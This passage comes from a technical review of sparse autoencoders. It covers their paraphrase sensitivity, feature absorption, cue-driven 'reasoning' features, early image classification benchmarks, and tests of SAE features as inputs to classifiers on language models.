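Width hardly mattered, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589 for the three widths. Raising $k$ improved reconstruction but greatly reduced sensitivity. In the widest SAE, the reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Longer training had a similar effect in a smaller SAE, where it lowered the error but cut rare-feature sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.65.

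Rewording can change which features are active because a TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so whether a feature is active depends on the scores of the others. If $k = 3$ and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 2.02 and 2.00, a paraphrase might change them to 4.9, 3.3, 1.99 and 2.03. The third feature's score has fallen by less than 2 percent, but the feature becomes inactive and the fourth replaces it. With a larger $k$, the cutoff is further down the ranking, where scores are close together and such swaps are common.

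Huang and colleagues confirmed that features near the cutoff are the most likely to drop out after paraphrasing. They sorted active features by *active margin*, the distance between a feature's score and the cutoff. Of the eighth closest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent of the eighth furthest from it. In one case, the original was "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" and the paraphrase called BIGBANG a group that surpasses language barriers. A feature that had ranked 128th, the last active place, fell to 155th.

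They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text before encoding them, although the SAEs were trained on single tokens. The exact figures may therefore not apply to the usual case, in which an SAE encodes one token at a time.

Features that fire on at least half of all inputs had much higher sensitivity, about 0.96 in the largest SAE, but frequent firing alone can produce a high score. A feature that fires on 95 percent of all texts would also fire on about 95 percent of paraphrases, even if the paraphrases were unrelated to the originals. Sensitivity doesn't correct for this, whereas the 2009 invariance score for image features divides by the rate at which a unit fires on random inputs.

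The two studies disagree on the effect of having more active features. Tian and colleagues found that, at a fixed width, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity, and this was roughly true of TopK SAEs too. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Tian and colleagues started mainly from the passages where a feature fires most strongly, far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues counted every feature that was active on the original text, including those barely above the cutoff. Both results can hold if a larger $k$ helps a feature fire on clear cases of its concept but also lets in many weak activations that disappear when the text is paraphrased.

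### Keeping features in the right order

Huang and colleagues used the diagnosis to design a repair, which they call *pairwise rank stabilization*. During training, they add a term to the loss for pairs of texts $x$ and $x'$ with the same meaning:

$$\lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features active on $x$, and $a_i(x')$ is the score of feature $i$ on the paraphrase. $B(x')$ is an average of the scores just below the cutoff on $x'$, weighted towards the highest. The term is zero when every $a_i(x')$ exceeds $B(x')$ by at least the small margin $\gamma$. A feature's strength can therefore differ between the two texts, as long as its score stays above those of the features that would replace it.

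On texts not used to design the method, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Trying instead to widen the gap at the cutoff for all inputs quadrupled the error and lowered sensitivity.

Even after the repair, a rare feature drops out of the code in about 45 percent of cases. The gain also depended on the model. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where it was already 0.929, but fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B, perhaps because only about 18 percent of inputs there had nearly tied scores, which left the method little to fix.

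Huang and colleagues also measured how much of the active set survived on the true paraphrase and on a mismatched one. Survival on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between the two grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so survival on the mismatched paraphrase must have risen by about 0.055. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from features that stay active whatever the next text is about, which would do little for a classifier.

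### General features with holes

A feature can also fail to fire on a text that clearly contains its concept, if the text is about a more specific case of that concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Any text about India is also about Asia, so one would expect an Asia feature and an India feature to fire together. But training penalizes an SAE for every active feature, and the SAE can reduce the penalty by using the India feature to represent Asia as well, which leaves the Asia feature off.

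Training favours this because it lowers the L1 penalty without worsening the reconstruction. Suppose the language model represents Asia and India by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Separate features for the two have an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature whose unit-length dictionary element points halfway between the two directions produces the same vector with a strength, and so a penalty, of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The Asia feature then fires on texts about Japan or Vietnam but not on texts about India.

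Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data with four known concepts. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, and the dictionary element for the specific concept pointed partly in the general concept's direction. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so better training won't remove it. They had first noticed absorption in language-model features for the first letter of a word. A feature for words that start with S would fire on most such words but miss a few for no obvious reason.

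First letters also provide a way to measure absorption. Researchers train a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise, for example, words that start with S, and find the SAE features that detect the same words. They then look for words that the probe gets right but on which those features are inactive, and check whether another active feature points in the probe's direction. If one does, it has absorbed the first-letter information. The probe finds this information in the same activations that the SAE receives, so the failure comes from the SAE and not from the language model.

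Absorption is easy to confuse with *feature splitting*, in which a wider SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as a division of the broad feature's texts among narrower features that hardly overlap. With absorption, the broad feature still exists but does not fire on part of its own concept. A linear probe can handle either if its training data cover all the cases, by giving positive weights to both the Asia and India features. A person who relies only on the feature labeled "Asia" will miss texts about India.

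When Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of a noun, the noun lost 20 to 60 percent of its active features. Absorption might explain some of this loss, since "yellow shovel" is a more specific case of "shovel", but they doubt that it explains most of it. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern as other types. In TopK SAEs some loss is unavoidable, because the number of active features is fixed and any feature for "yellow" must replace another.

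They also found that about 60 percent of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where these features disappeared, the encoder's raw output for about 80 percent of them was close to zero instead of strongly negative, which suggests that the evidence for them had faded and nothing was actively suppressing them. The language model may have used the information and then stopped representing it, in which case an SAE that reads one layer at one token captures only part of what the model represents about the shovel.

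### A few words can be enough

The features discussed so far fail to fire when their concept is present, but others fire when it is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that earlier researchers would have called reasoning features because they fire much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. These solutions also contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature for those phrases would look just like a feature for reasoning.

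For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, one study took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text and found the tokens that activated each feature most. Inserting a few of these tokens into ordinary, non-reasoning web text activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues counted a feature if the best of several ways of inserting tokens raised its average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Counting only rises of at least 0.8 lowers the share in their three main models to between 23 and 66 percent, which is still a lot for features that are supposed to track a way of thinking.

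They tested 248 of the remaining features using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then tried to write texts without reasoning that would activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that would not. Every feature had failures of both kinds, and none met the standard for a reasoning feature. A paraphrase counted as a failure only if it kept the feature below 5 percent of its highest activation. But Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few such texts, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary rewording.

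Ma and colleagues also give a reason sparsity would favour cues over the behaviour they accompany. Suppose a reasoning text's activation consists of a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction, and equally strong variation spread over 100 other directions, because people can express the same argument in many ways. Each of those directions then typically has a strength of about 0.1. Even if the dictionary matches the directions perfectly, the usual L1 penalty shrinks every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller strength to zero. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.2, the cue survives with a strength of 0.8, but each of the other directions survives only about 5 percent of the time, so the code loses most of the reasoning.

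Makhzani and Frey argued that a sparse code, because its capacity is limited, leaves out irrelevant detail. In Ma and colleagues' model, it leaves out whatever is spread thinly, and a complex concept that people can express in many ways is spread more thinly than a catchphrase. Ma and colleagues say the model is a simplification, and their experiments cover only single features. A group of features could still represent reasoning together even if none does so alone.

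### Features that should notice the wording

Many SAE features, like the one for the word "parcel", should follow the wording, so a low score on a paraphrase test is not always a fault. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start with features that do not. The more reproducible features more often detect how words function in context. Those that fail to reappear often detect letter patterns, capital letters, prefixes or punctuation, so rewording is expected to change most of them. Huang and colleagues accept that some of their rare features may properly encode vocabulary or grammar, and leave open whether the features that drop out correspond to lost concepts.

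A feature that responds to the word "parcel" could score 1 in Tian and colleagues' method, because the passages that GPT-4.1-mini writes for it would all contain the word. But a paraphrase that replaces the word would turn the feature off and lower its score in Huang and colleagues' method. Running both tests on the same features would help separate word detectors from unreliable features. A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is probably a reliable detector of particular words, and one that fails both is probably unreliable.

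Neither test measures how strongly a feature fires. Both count a feature as invariant if it stays on but drops to a quarter of its strength, even though that drop can change a linear probe's decision.

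## Classification benchmarks on images

The claim that sparse autoencoders classify well was originally based on error rates that Makhzani and Frey reported on two small image datasets. Those results are now of historical interest, since few researchers still train sparse autoencoders on pixels to compete on accuracy.

### The original error rates

Makhzani and Frey applied the frozen-feature test to k-sparse autoencoders with 1,000 features on MNIST and 4,000 on NORB. They ran the same test on three other methods that learn features without labels: restricted Boltzmann machines, denoising autoencoders and dropout autoencoders. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore images with some pixels deleted (here 20 percent), and a dropout autoencoder switches off a random half of its hidden units at each training step. None of the three limits how many features are active for an input. The table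 gives the percentage of test images that the classifier got wrong.

| Features | MNIST | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20 | 23 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.81 | 10.6 |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80 | 10.1 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95 | 9.5 |
| Dropout and denoising combined | 1.60 | not reported |
| k-sparse autoencoder, best $k$ | 1.35 ($k = 25$) | 8.6 ($k = 150$) |

The k-sparse autoencoder did best on both datasets, but even the weakest competitor achieved about 90 percent of its improvement over pixels on MNIST and 86 percent on NORB. On MNIST, its lead over the combined method is 25 of 10,000 test images, so another sample of digits could change it noticeably. Its lead over denoising on NORB is more reliable, at about 220 of 24,300 images.

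The lead also depends on a good choice of $k$. On MNIST the error was 1.54 percent at $k = 40$ and 1.35 percent at $k = 25$, but 2.10 percent at $k = 10$, which is worse than every competing method. On NORB the best $k$ lay between 200, where the error was 10.4 percent, and 75, where it was 9.5 percent. Makhzani and Frey attribute this dependence to features changing from local marks to global shapes as $k$ falls. Local marks are too primitive for a linear classifier to combine into a digit, while a feature close to a whole digit presumably does not help much with another person's handwriting.

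This pattern fits poorly with the theorem about incoherent dictionaries. For a given coherence, the theorem's condition is easier to meet when $k$ is smaller, so the sparsest code should have done well if the accuracy came from a stable active set. The theorem could still be relevant if dictionaries become much more coherent at small $k$, but checking this would require measuring the coherence.

The classifier used a denser code than the one used to learn the dictionary, with $3k$ active features on MNIST and $2k$ on NORB, which is 7.5 percent of the dictionary in both cases. Makhzani and Frey chose these multiples using held-out images, so the best sparsity for classification was different from the best sparsity for learning the dictionary.

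Sparse autoencoders lost their advantage once the encoder was fine-tuned with labels. A deep k-sparse network then had an error of 0.97 percent on MNIST and 7.4 percent on NORB, compared with 0.85 and 7.0 percent for a deep dropout autoencoder. Both kinds of pretraining still greatly reduced the error on NORB, where a network trained from random weights had an error of 12.7 percent.

### Why NORB is weak evidence of invariance

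NORB contains photographs of 50 toys, such as trucks and four-legged animals, from many angles and under several lightings. A classifier has to give the same answer for a truck photographed from the front and from the side, but it can do this without features that are invariant to pose. The training and test sets contain different toys but the same angles and lightings, so the logistic regression is trained on labelled examples of trucks from every direction. It can combine a front-view feature with a side-view feature, as with the slant-specific features for a 7.

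Makhzani and Frey could have used this dataset to test invariance directly, by counting how many features stayed active when the same toy was shown at two neighbouring angles. Goodfellow and colleagues had done a similar test with video four years earlier. Makhzani and Frey reported only error rates, pictures of the filters and histograms of the activations, none of which measures invariance.

### Digits with rotations and backgrounds

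Benchmarks with controlled nuisance variation already existed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures* (Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues, 2007) made harder versions of MNIST by rotating each digit through a random angle, filling the background with random noise or a patch of a photograph, or combining rotation with photographic backgrounds. Each version had 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images.

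They compared stacked autoencoders (three layers, each trained to reconstruct the output of the one below) with a deep belief network, which stacks restricted Boltzmann machines in the same way. They also tested a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images, and a plain network with one hidden layer. The table shows error rates in percent.

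| Digits | Stacked autoencoders | Deep belief network | SVM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.46 | 3.11 | 3.03 | 4.69 |
| Rotated | 11.43 | 12.30 | 10.38 | 17.62 |
| Noise background | 11.28 | 6.73 | 14.58 | 20.04 |
| Photograph background | 23.00 | 16.31 | 22.61 | 27.41 |
| Rotated, photograph background | 24.09 | 28.51 | 32.62 | 42.17 |

The stacked autoencoders beat the plain network on every benchmark, but their error more than tripled when the digits were rotated, and the SVM did slightly better. A digit's rotation carries some information about which digit it is, but that affects all the methods alike. Sohn and Lee later got a much larger improvement on rotated digits by building rotated copies of each filter into the network.

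The autoencoders did better than the SVM on images with noise backgrounds, but no better on images with photographic backgrounds. This is probably because independent noise cannot be compressed, so a network with limited capacity leaves it out, whereas encoding a photograph's edges and textures helps the network rebuild the image. Larochelle and colleagues tested this with six kinds of background, ranging from independent noise to smooth patterns in which neighbouring pixels were similar. As the correlation between pixels grew, all the methods made more errors and the advantage of the deep networks shrank.

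In a preliminary trial on the cluttered version of NORB, the stacked autoencoders had an error of 48.0 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the plain network. Larochelle and colleagues concluded that such models need a way to direct their capacity toward what predicts the label.

These experiments provide little evidence about sparsity, because the autoencoders had no sparsity penalty and every layer was fine-tuned with labels. The autoencoders' results on the two tasks with photographs are also suspiciously similar, given that one task is clearly harder than the other. Larochelle and colleagues suspected that the similarity came from sensitivity to the training settings. Makhzani and Frey did not report results on any of these variants, although invariant features are supposed to ignore this kind of nuisance variation.

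### Structure matters more than the learning algorithm

In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods, using the same procedure for each. They learned 1,600 features from patches of 6 by 6 pixels, applied them at every position in an image, summed each feature's responses within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear SVM on the resulting 6,400 numbers.

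One of the other methods was K-means, which sorts patches into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a dictionary element. Coates and colleagues encoded a patch with K-means in two ways. The "hard" version switches on only the feature for the nearest centre. The "triangle" version sets each feature to how much closer than average its centre is to the patch, or to zero if the centre is further away than average.

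| Method | Activity for one patch | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | NORB error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, hard | one feature | 68.6 | 3.1 |
| Sparse Boltzmann machine | low on average | 72.4 | 3.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | low on average | 73.4 | 3.1 |
| K-means, triangle | about half the features | 77.9 | 3.0 |

The least sparse code did best on both datasets. On NORB, the error rates of four quite different codes were within a percentage point of each other, and all were less than half the 8.6 percent that Makhzani and Frey later reported for the same version of the dataset. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the classifier, but the main difference is probably that Coates and colleagues applied small filters across the image and pooled the responses, while each k-sparse feature covered the whole image at a fixed position.

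Small changes to this procedure lowered accuracy as much as a change of algorithm did. Applying the filters at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 3 points, and using every fourth pixel lowered it by at least 5. By comparison, the sparse autoencoder scored 4.5 points below the best K-means code. Increasing the number of features from 1,600 to 4,000 raised the K-means result to 79.6 percent. Coates and colleagues attribute the effect of size to separability, which improves with the number of nonlinear features, however they are learned.

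### The dictionary or the encoding

A sparse code depends on a dictionary and a rule for encoding an input with it. Makhzani and Frey varied both together, so their results cannot show which one was responsible for the accuracy. Coates and Ng (2011) had separated the two effects in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* by combining each of nine dictionaries with each of several encoders.

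Some of the dictionaries came from training, including one from a sparse autoencoder and one from sparse coding. Another consisted of patches picked at random from the training images, and another of random numbers. The simplest encoder was the soft threshold, which is a ReLU with the same offset $\alpha$ for every feature:

$$f_j = \max(0,\; d_j^\top x - \alpha)$$

A second set of features does the same for $-d_j$, so that strong negative matches also count. The table gives cross-validation accuracy (%) on the CIFAR-10 training set. The "usual" encoder is the one normally paired with the dictionary, which for random patches and random numbers is the formula above with $\alpha = 0$.

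| Dictionary | Usual encoder | One active feature | Soft threshold | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 70.5 | 65.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Random patches | 76.0 | 70.1 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 68.8 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Changing the encoder moved accuracy by about 8 points for every dictionary, while switching among the lower three dictionaries moved it by 2 or 3. On this benchmark, the dictionary trained with a sparse autoencoder did no better than random patches from the data with any of the four encoders, and it was 1.4 points worse with the soft threshold.

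On the harder images in the cluttered version of NORB, a dictionary of random patches reached 95.0 percent accuracy with sparse coding as the encoder, compared with 94.1 percent for a dictionary learned by sparse coding and 94.4 percent for a recent convolutional network. Incoherence does not easily explain this result, because random sampling does not prevent patches from resembling each other.

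Sparsity in the encoding helped up to a point. Raising the threshold above zero added 2.1 points for random patches and 2.7 for random numbers, but allowing only one active feature gave the worst result in every row. Makhzani and Frey also found that an intermediate $k$ worked best.

The kind of sparse encoder mattered most when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, which provides only 30 labelled images per category, sparse coding reached 72.6 percent accuracy with either random or learned dictionary elements. The soft threshold reached 64.3 percent with random elements and 67.7 percent with learned ones. When Coates and Ng set the threshold separately for each input so that exactly 20 features were active, much as a TopK encoder does, accuracy with the learned dictionary rose to 70.1 percent.

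Sparse coding also beat the soft threshold on STL-10, a set of photographs with 100 labelled images per category, with 59.0 percent accuracy against 54.9 percent. On CIFAR-10, the two had nearly identical accuracy when labels were plentiful.

This seems to conflict with Luther and Seung, who found that sparse codes of digits were slightly worse than pixels when there were few labels. But Coates and Ng pooled each feature over regions of the image before classifying, which reduces the effect of small warps, while Luther and Seung classified the unpooled code.

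Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary mainly needs to cover the input space, so that a few elements lie close to any given patch. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, where each element has to cover more of that space. Their results come from small patches, and the thousands of features in a k-sparse autoencoder for whole images may cover the input space more thinly. Makhzani and Frey did not test a dictionary of random images, so it is unclear how much training contributed to their 1.35 percent error rate.

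### Training for invariance instead of reconstruction

By 2014, features from networks not trained to reconstruct their input had overtaken these methods. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014) took up to 16,000 image patches, made at least 100 altered copies of each by shifting, rotating, rescaling and recolouring it, and trained a network to recognise which patch a copy came from. A linear SVM on the network's features beat the best earlier unsupervised results on STL-10, CIFAR-10 and two Caltech datasets, and the gain was largest when labels were few.

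Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe sparsity as one of the classical ways of seeking invariance, and say their own objective trains for it directly. As with later networks trained on pairs of altered images, someone has to choose which alterations the network learns to ignore. The paper's example is a network that has learned to ignore colour, which will have trouble telling a black panther from a puma.

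### How researchers score frozen features now

Researchers still use the frozen-feature test, though the methods it was designed for have fallen out of use. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, a 2025 review, lists linear probes, nearest-neighbour classifiers and full fine-tuning as the usual ways of scoring a pretrained network. It reports that DINO, a network trained to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, beat other methods of a similar size by 3.5 points with a linear probe and by 7.9 points with nearest neighbours.

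The second figure is more relevant to invariance because a nearest-neighbour classifier, unlike a linear probe, cannot learn to cancel nuisance variation. The features Ranzato and colleagues learned in 2007 did badly on this test with photographs.

The standard benchmark is now ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a later network of the same family, with 7 billion parameters, and tests it by training a linear classifier on the single vector that the frozen network produces for the whole image. Its score on the main ImageNet test came within 0.7 to 0.9 points of the best networks trained on images with captions. Networks trained on billions of labelled images had scored between 89.0 and 89.5 percent, though under slightly different test conditions.

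High accuracy of this kind does not imply that the features ignore pose. *PoseBench* (2026) uses frozen features to examine what networks encode about an object's pose, which also varies in NORB. It cites earlier work in which such networks represented object surfaces well but not consistently across large changes of viewpoint.

### Sparse autoencoders on top of vision models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for images now usually take their input from one of these frozen networks. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve classification. They trained SAEs on the whole-image vectors of three networks, with eight times as many features as the vector has entries. They trained one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE features, with identical settings. The table gives ImageNet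 accuracy in percent.

| Frozen network | How it was trained | Original vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | on images without labels | 83.23 | 83.84 |
| CLIP | on images with captions | 79.67 | 81.85 |
| ResNet | on ImageNet labels | 80.14 | 78.28 |

The gains of 0.6 and 2.2 points are far smaller than the improvement over pixels in 2014, since the baseline is much stronger. Some of the gain may not come from sparsity. Olson and colleagues trained the SAEs on the same ImageNet images as the classifier, and they suspect this made the categories easier to fit. They also say that more careful tuning might have raised the baseline, but they lacked the computing power to do it.

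An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same accuracy as the original vectors, so the larger number of features did not noticeably improve accuracy by itself. This control favours sparsity, but high penalties lowered CLIP's accuracy, while DINOv2 tolerated a wide range of penalties. The choice between ReLU, TopK and a third type of SAE made little difference to classification.

SAEs helped more with interpreting the networks than with improving their accuracy. Olson and colleagues found 90 features near the end of DINOv2 that each fired on a complete group of related ImageNet categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. A whale feature has to fire on both orcas and grey whales despite their differences, which is a form of invariance. This invariance probably reflects how DINOv2 already represents images, and the SAE makes it available as a single number.

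Later studies mostly use classification to evaluate an SAE rather than to improve on the underlying network. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained linear probes on SAE features for 100 ImageNet categories, then removed the features with the largest weights for a category and measured how far accuracy on that category fell. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaced CLIP's internal vectors with SAE reconstructions that used only the top features for each category. With 10 or 50 features, this beat plain CLIP on satellite images and on textures. Because the features were selected separately for each category, the selection may have supplied some of the information.

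*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) revisited Coates and Ng's question about dictionaries by comparing trained SAEs on CLIP with SAEs that had random weights. The comparison was done by eye, using images that activated rarely used features, without a classifier. Some trained features at two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many at the other two remained ambiguous, and the difference from random SAEs was not always sharp.

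The usual measures of SAE quality do not show which dictionaries are good either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on three vision networks and scored how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a short description of it. Reconstruction error, sparsity and the coherence of the dictionary did not correlate with this score or with one another. Makhzani and Frey had proposed low coherence as a measure of invariance, but in these networks it did not indicate which SAEs had features that a description could capture.

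## Classification with features of language-model SAEs

Researchers test language-model SAEs with the same frozen-feature test as SAEs on pixels, but the baseline is a linear probe on the model's raw activations. In the largest comparison so far, SAE features sometimes beat this baseline on individual datasets but gave no consistent improvement.

### From a text to a classifier

An SAE on a language model produces one code per token, so a text of 200 tokens has 200 codes, which must be reduced to one for a classifier. The simplest choice is the code at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. The alternative is to pool by taking each feature's maximum, mean or sum over all the tokens. Taking the maximum is the text version of max-pooling over positions in an image. If a feature detects complaints about late delivery, its maximum should be about the same whether the complaint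 comes at the start of a message or at the end. A sum grows with the length of the text, and a mean shrinks when one relevant sentence sits among many irrelevant ones.

The next step is to choose features. Let $m_i^{+}$ be the average pooled activation of feature $i$ over the training texts that belong to the class, and $m_i^{-}$ its average over those that do not. The usual method computes the gap

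$$\Delta_i = \left|m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\right|$$

and keeps the $k$ features with the largest gaps. Suppose that the late-delivery feature averages 3.0 on complaints and 0.2 on other messages, while a feature for the word "parcel" averages 1.5 and 1.4. The gaps are 2.8 and 0.1, so the late-delivery feature stays and the "parcel" feature goes. Logistic regression then learns one weight for each remaining feature.

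*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) builds its SAE probes this way. It compares them with linear probes on the raw activations, a probe that measures how close a text is to the average example of each class, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

### Why a few features might be enough

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its code loses some information, and probes trained on it aren't expected to beat probes on the raw activations when labels are plentiful. The case for SAE probes is that they might help in harder conditions, such as when labels are scarce.

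A probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the vector. With 20 labelled texts it can fit almost any labelling, and many probes that fit those texts will do badly on new ones. If the SAE has isolated the concept in one feature, training only has to select that feature and fit one weight. Wrong labels should also do less harm, because a probe with 16 weights, one per SAE feature, is much less able to fit them.

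The selection step also depends on the labels, which weakens this argument. A feature that fires at random on 10 percent of texts has a 0.8 percent chance of firing on both of two positive examples and on neither of two negative ones. Among 1,000 such features, about eight would look like perfect detectors.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the argument on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained at Google. They used 113 two-way classification tasks, with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks included recognising headlines that had appeared on a newspaper's front page and telling whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their SAE probes used either 16 or 128 features from the last token's code.

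Five kinds of classifier took the raw activations as input: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Someone who needs a classifier would normally try several methods and keep the one that does best on held-out validation texts. Kantamneni and colleagues followed this procedure twice for each dataset, first choosing among the baselines alone and then among the baselines and SAE probes, and recorded the chosen method's AUC on the test texts each time. The difference between the two test AUCs measures what SAEs add for someone who already has the baselines, and it can be negative. If an SAE probe beats the best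 baseline by 0.91 to 0.90 on validation but scores 0.87 on the test texts, where the baseline scores 0.89, the difference is −0.02.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | nothing (up to 1,024 training texts) | picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | no average gain |
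| Label noise | up to 50 percent of training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Covariate shift | test texts differed in kind from training texts | often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because validation scores are a poor guide when label noise corrupts the validation labels or covariate shift makes the test texts differ in kind from the validation texts. With noisy labels, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on a fair number of datasets, but it did worse as the noise increased, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

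The scarce-data result is hard to interpret. With very few examples, almost every method had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, so the experiment there mostly measures the effect of using an SAE probe by default. Including several SAE probes also gave more chances to pick one that did well by luck. They therefore also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes were worse on average in every condition.

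The experiments used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, which may also have biased the comparison. If a model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, using layer 20 hurts a probe restricted to a few features more than one that can add up weak evidence from the whole vector. A replication on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs also found no average gain, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. The replication did not test covariate shift.

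The experiment is also relevant to the older claim that encouraging sparsity improves classification. Among SAEs of the same width, those with more active features made better probes, and probes on 128 features beat probes on 16. Width had little effect. Among eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

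### A detector that missed the French

The covariate-shift test comes closest to testing invariance. It used eight datasets, each with 300 altered test texts. Two datasets had harder versions of the grammar and logic tasks, three had texts in another language, and three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUC above 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French texts. When Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

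The researchers also considered whether the probes failed because they relied on features connected with the task only by accident. For three of the datasets, they took the eight features with the largest gaps and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, while the third needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so the features mostly failed to carry over. The descriptions were also an imperfect guide. Of the eight "living room" features, the one that did best on French had a label about laboratory equipment, and o1 had ranked it last.

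A detector for an English phrase does not have to respond to its French translation, and the training data contained no French. But logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better overall, so they contained usable information that the SAE probes missed. These results come from a small sample of eight datasets and one SAE.

### Finding mistakes in the data

SAE features were better at exposing faults in datasets. CoLA is a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues then asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25 percent of them.

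All the classifiers were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels. On the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the single feature did best, followed by a probe on 128 features, and logistic regression on the raw activations did much worse. This is the study's best support for the idea that a restricted probe resists bad labels, probably because a probe on one feature has almost no capacity to learn the errors.

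In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers also found the same two problems using logistic regression, by looking at the sentences and tokens it scored highest.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that early signs in favour of SAEs, including in their own work, disappeared when they put as much effort into the baselines. They present the study as one data point, not as a case against SAEs in general. They still see a practical advantage in SAEs, because descriptions of the features already exist and a set of features can separate several cues, whereas a linear classifier gives a single direction.

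Defenders of SAEs reply that labelled classification is the wrong test, because SAEs are for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, and a labelled dataset has already named the concept. On this view, even a perfect SAE could do worse than a probe on raw activations. Probably no feature means "appeared on the front page", but the probe can combine thousands of weak hints. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. This is a reasonable defence of using SAEs for exploration, but defenders who make it give up the claim that SAE features are better inputs for a classifier.

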